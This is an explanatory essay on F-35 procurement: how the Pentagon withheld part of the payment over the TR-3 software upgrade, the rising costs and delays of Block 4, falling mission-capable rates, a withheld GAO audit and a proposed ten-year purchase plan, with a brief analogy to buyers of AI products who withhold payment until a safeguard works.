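The Pentagon withheld only about 6% of the price of a fighter that could not do its main job. Lots 18 and 19 cost $24 billion for up to 296 aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026), or about $81 million each.

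The programme also softened the penalty for late delivery. When Lockheed could no longer earn most of its on-time delivery fees, officials redirected more than $200 million of that money to pay the company for better software labs, repairs and test equipment. This may have sped up the work, but it also showed Lockheed that it could miss a deadline and still receive some of the money.

An AI buyer could likewise accept a product for limited use and withhold part of the price until a promised safeguard works. The amount withheld should reflect what the buyer cannot yet do with the product, and the supplier should be able to earn it only by making the safeguard work.

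### The upgrades in 2025 and 2026

Lockheed delivered a record 191 F-35s in 2025 and had cleared the backlog of parked aircraft by May (Losey, 2026, *Lockheed delivered record 191 F-35s as it cleared out TR-3 backlog*). But 93 of the 191 were overdue from earlier years, according to UNN's *Lockheed Martin reports record F-35 deliveries with two-year delay*, so only 98 were due that year.

Lockheed says it completed the TR-3 upgrade in 2025, but the Pentagon's contract managers said it had not met all the requirements by 8 January 2026. The Pentagon's testing office judged TR-3 mostly unusable for much of the 2025 fiscal year, according to ЦАМТО's *Программа модернизации ПО истребителей F-35 "Лайтнинг-2" фактически стагнирует*, a Russian article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. The article also puts the withheld payment at about $7 million per aircraft, but GAO's figure of $5 million is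 more reliable because GAO audited the programme directly.

When the Pentagon awarded the TR-3 contract in 2018, it was expected to cost $712 million, according to The Edge Singapore. It now costs $1.9 billion. The delay also held up Block 4, a larger set of new weapons, sensors and other improvements that depends on TR-3. The Pentagon first planned to deliver 66 Block 4 improvements by 2026 but now expects to deliver fewer by 2031. Block 4's estimated cost had already risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021.

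The Block 4 contract of May 2023 has better staging. The Pentagon decides whether to begin advanced development of an improvement, then makes a second decision after the preliminary design, before it sets a production date. This lets it drop or change a weak design before Lockheed builds it into aircraft.

Across the fleet, F-35s could perform all their assigned missions 25% of the time in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 38% in 2021, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials attributed part of the latest fall to corrosion, scarce parts and new jets that lacked working software.

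GAO also completed its 2026 audit of production and upgrades, but the Pentagon marked it as controlled information and blocked its release. According to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026), this was the first time in more than two decades that the public could not read the annual review. Britain, a partner in the programme, had not seen it either.

### Would waiting have been better?

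Supporters of the programme argue that waiting would also have cost money and left air forces with older aircraft. Suppose a delay had forced the Pentagon to extend the lives of 300 old fighters at $5 million each. The work would have cost $1.5 billion, slightly more than the 2018 refit estimate. Pilots would also have had fewer years to learn to use the F-35.

The aircraft has proved useful in combat. It helped suppress Iran's air defences in 2025, and Dutch F-35s shot down Russian drones over Poland the same year. Schmidt told Congress that the F-35 performs very well against the threats it was designed for, but that those threats keep changing. The full test report is classified, so outsiders cannot check his summary.

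GAO's audits are good evidence that the programme was late and expensive. The estimated cost of developing and buying the aircraft rose by $163 billion between 2001 and 2012, and GAO named concurrency and inadequate knowledge as major causes. But the audits cannot show what a slower programme would have cost, because there was no such programme to compare. They also cannot show how much it was worth to have the F-35 available for a particular war.

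The evidence is stronger against ordering jets at the same rate after the TR-3 upgrade ran into trouble. Early production is supposed to get aircraft to pilots sooner, which does not happen if the jets go into storage. A smaller order might have raised prices and led some suppliers to lose staff, but it could also have freed money for spare parts, which the existing fleet badly needed.

### The proposed ten-year order

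In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a plan for the US to buy 850 F-35s over ten years, according to the company's *New Framework Agreement for Multiyear F-35 Production and Sustainment* (2026). Lockheed would build 156 aircraft a year, including those for allies, and invest at least $7 billion in the programme. It says that replacing yearly contracts would save taxpayers billions of dollars.

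The Pentagon would get the discount by giving up break points that it had hardly used. But American multiyear contracts usually require the government to pay a charge if it cancels the later years, so cutting orders could cost more than it does now if Block 4 fails its tests in 2030.

The plan is not yet binding. Congress must approve the multiyear purchase and provide the money, and the government and Lockheed still have to agree on prices and terms. Congress could approve only the first few lots and make the rest depend on Lockheed delivering combat-ready aircraft on time.
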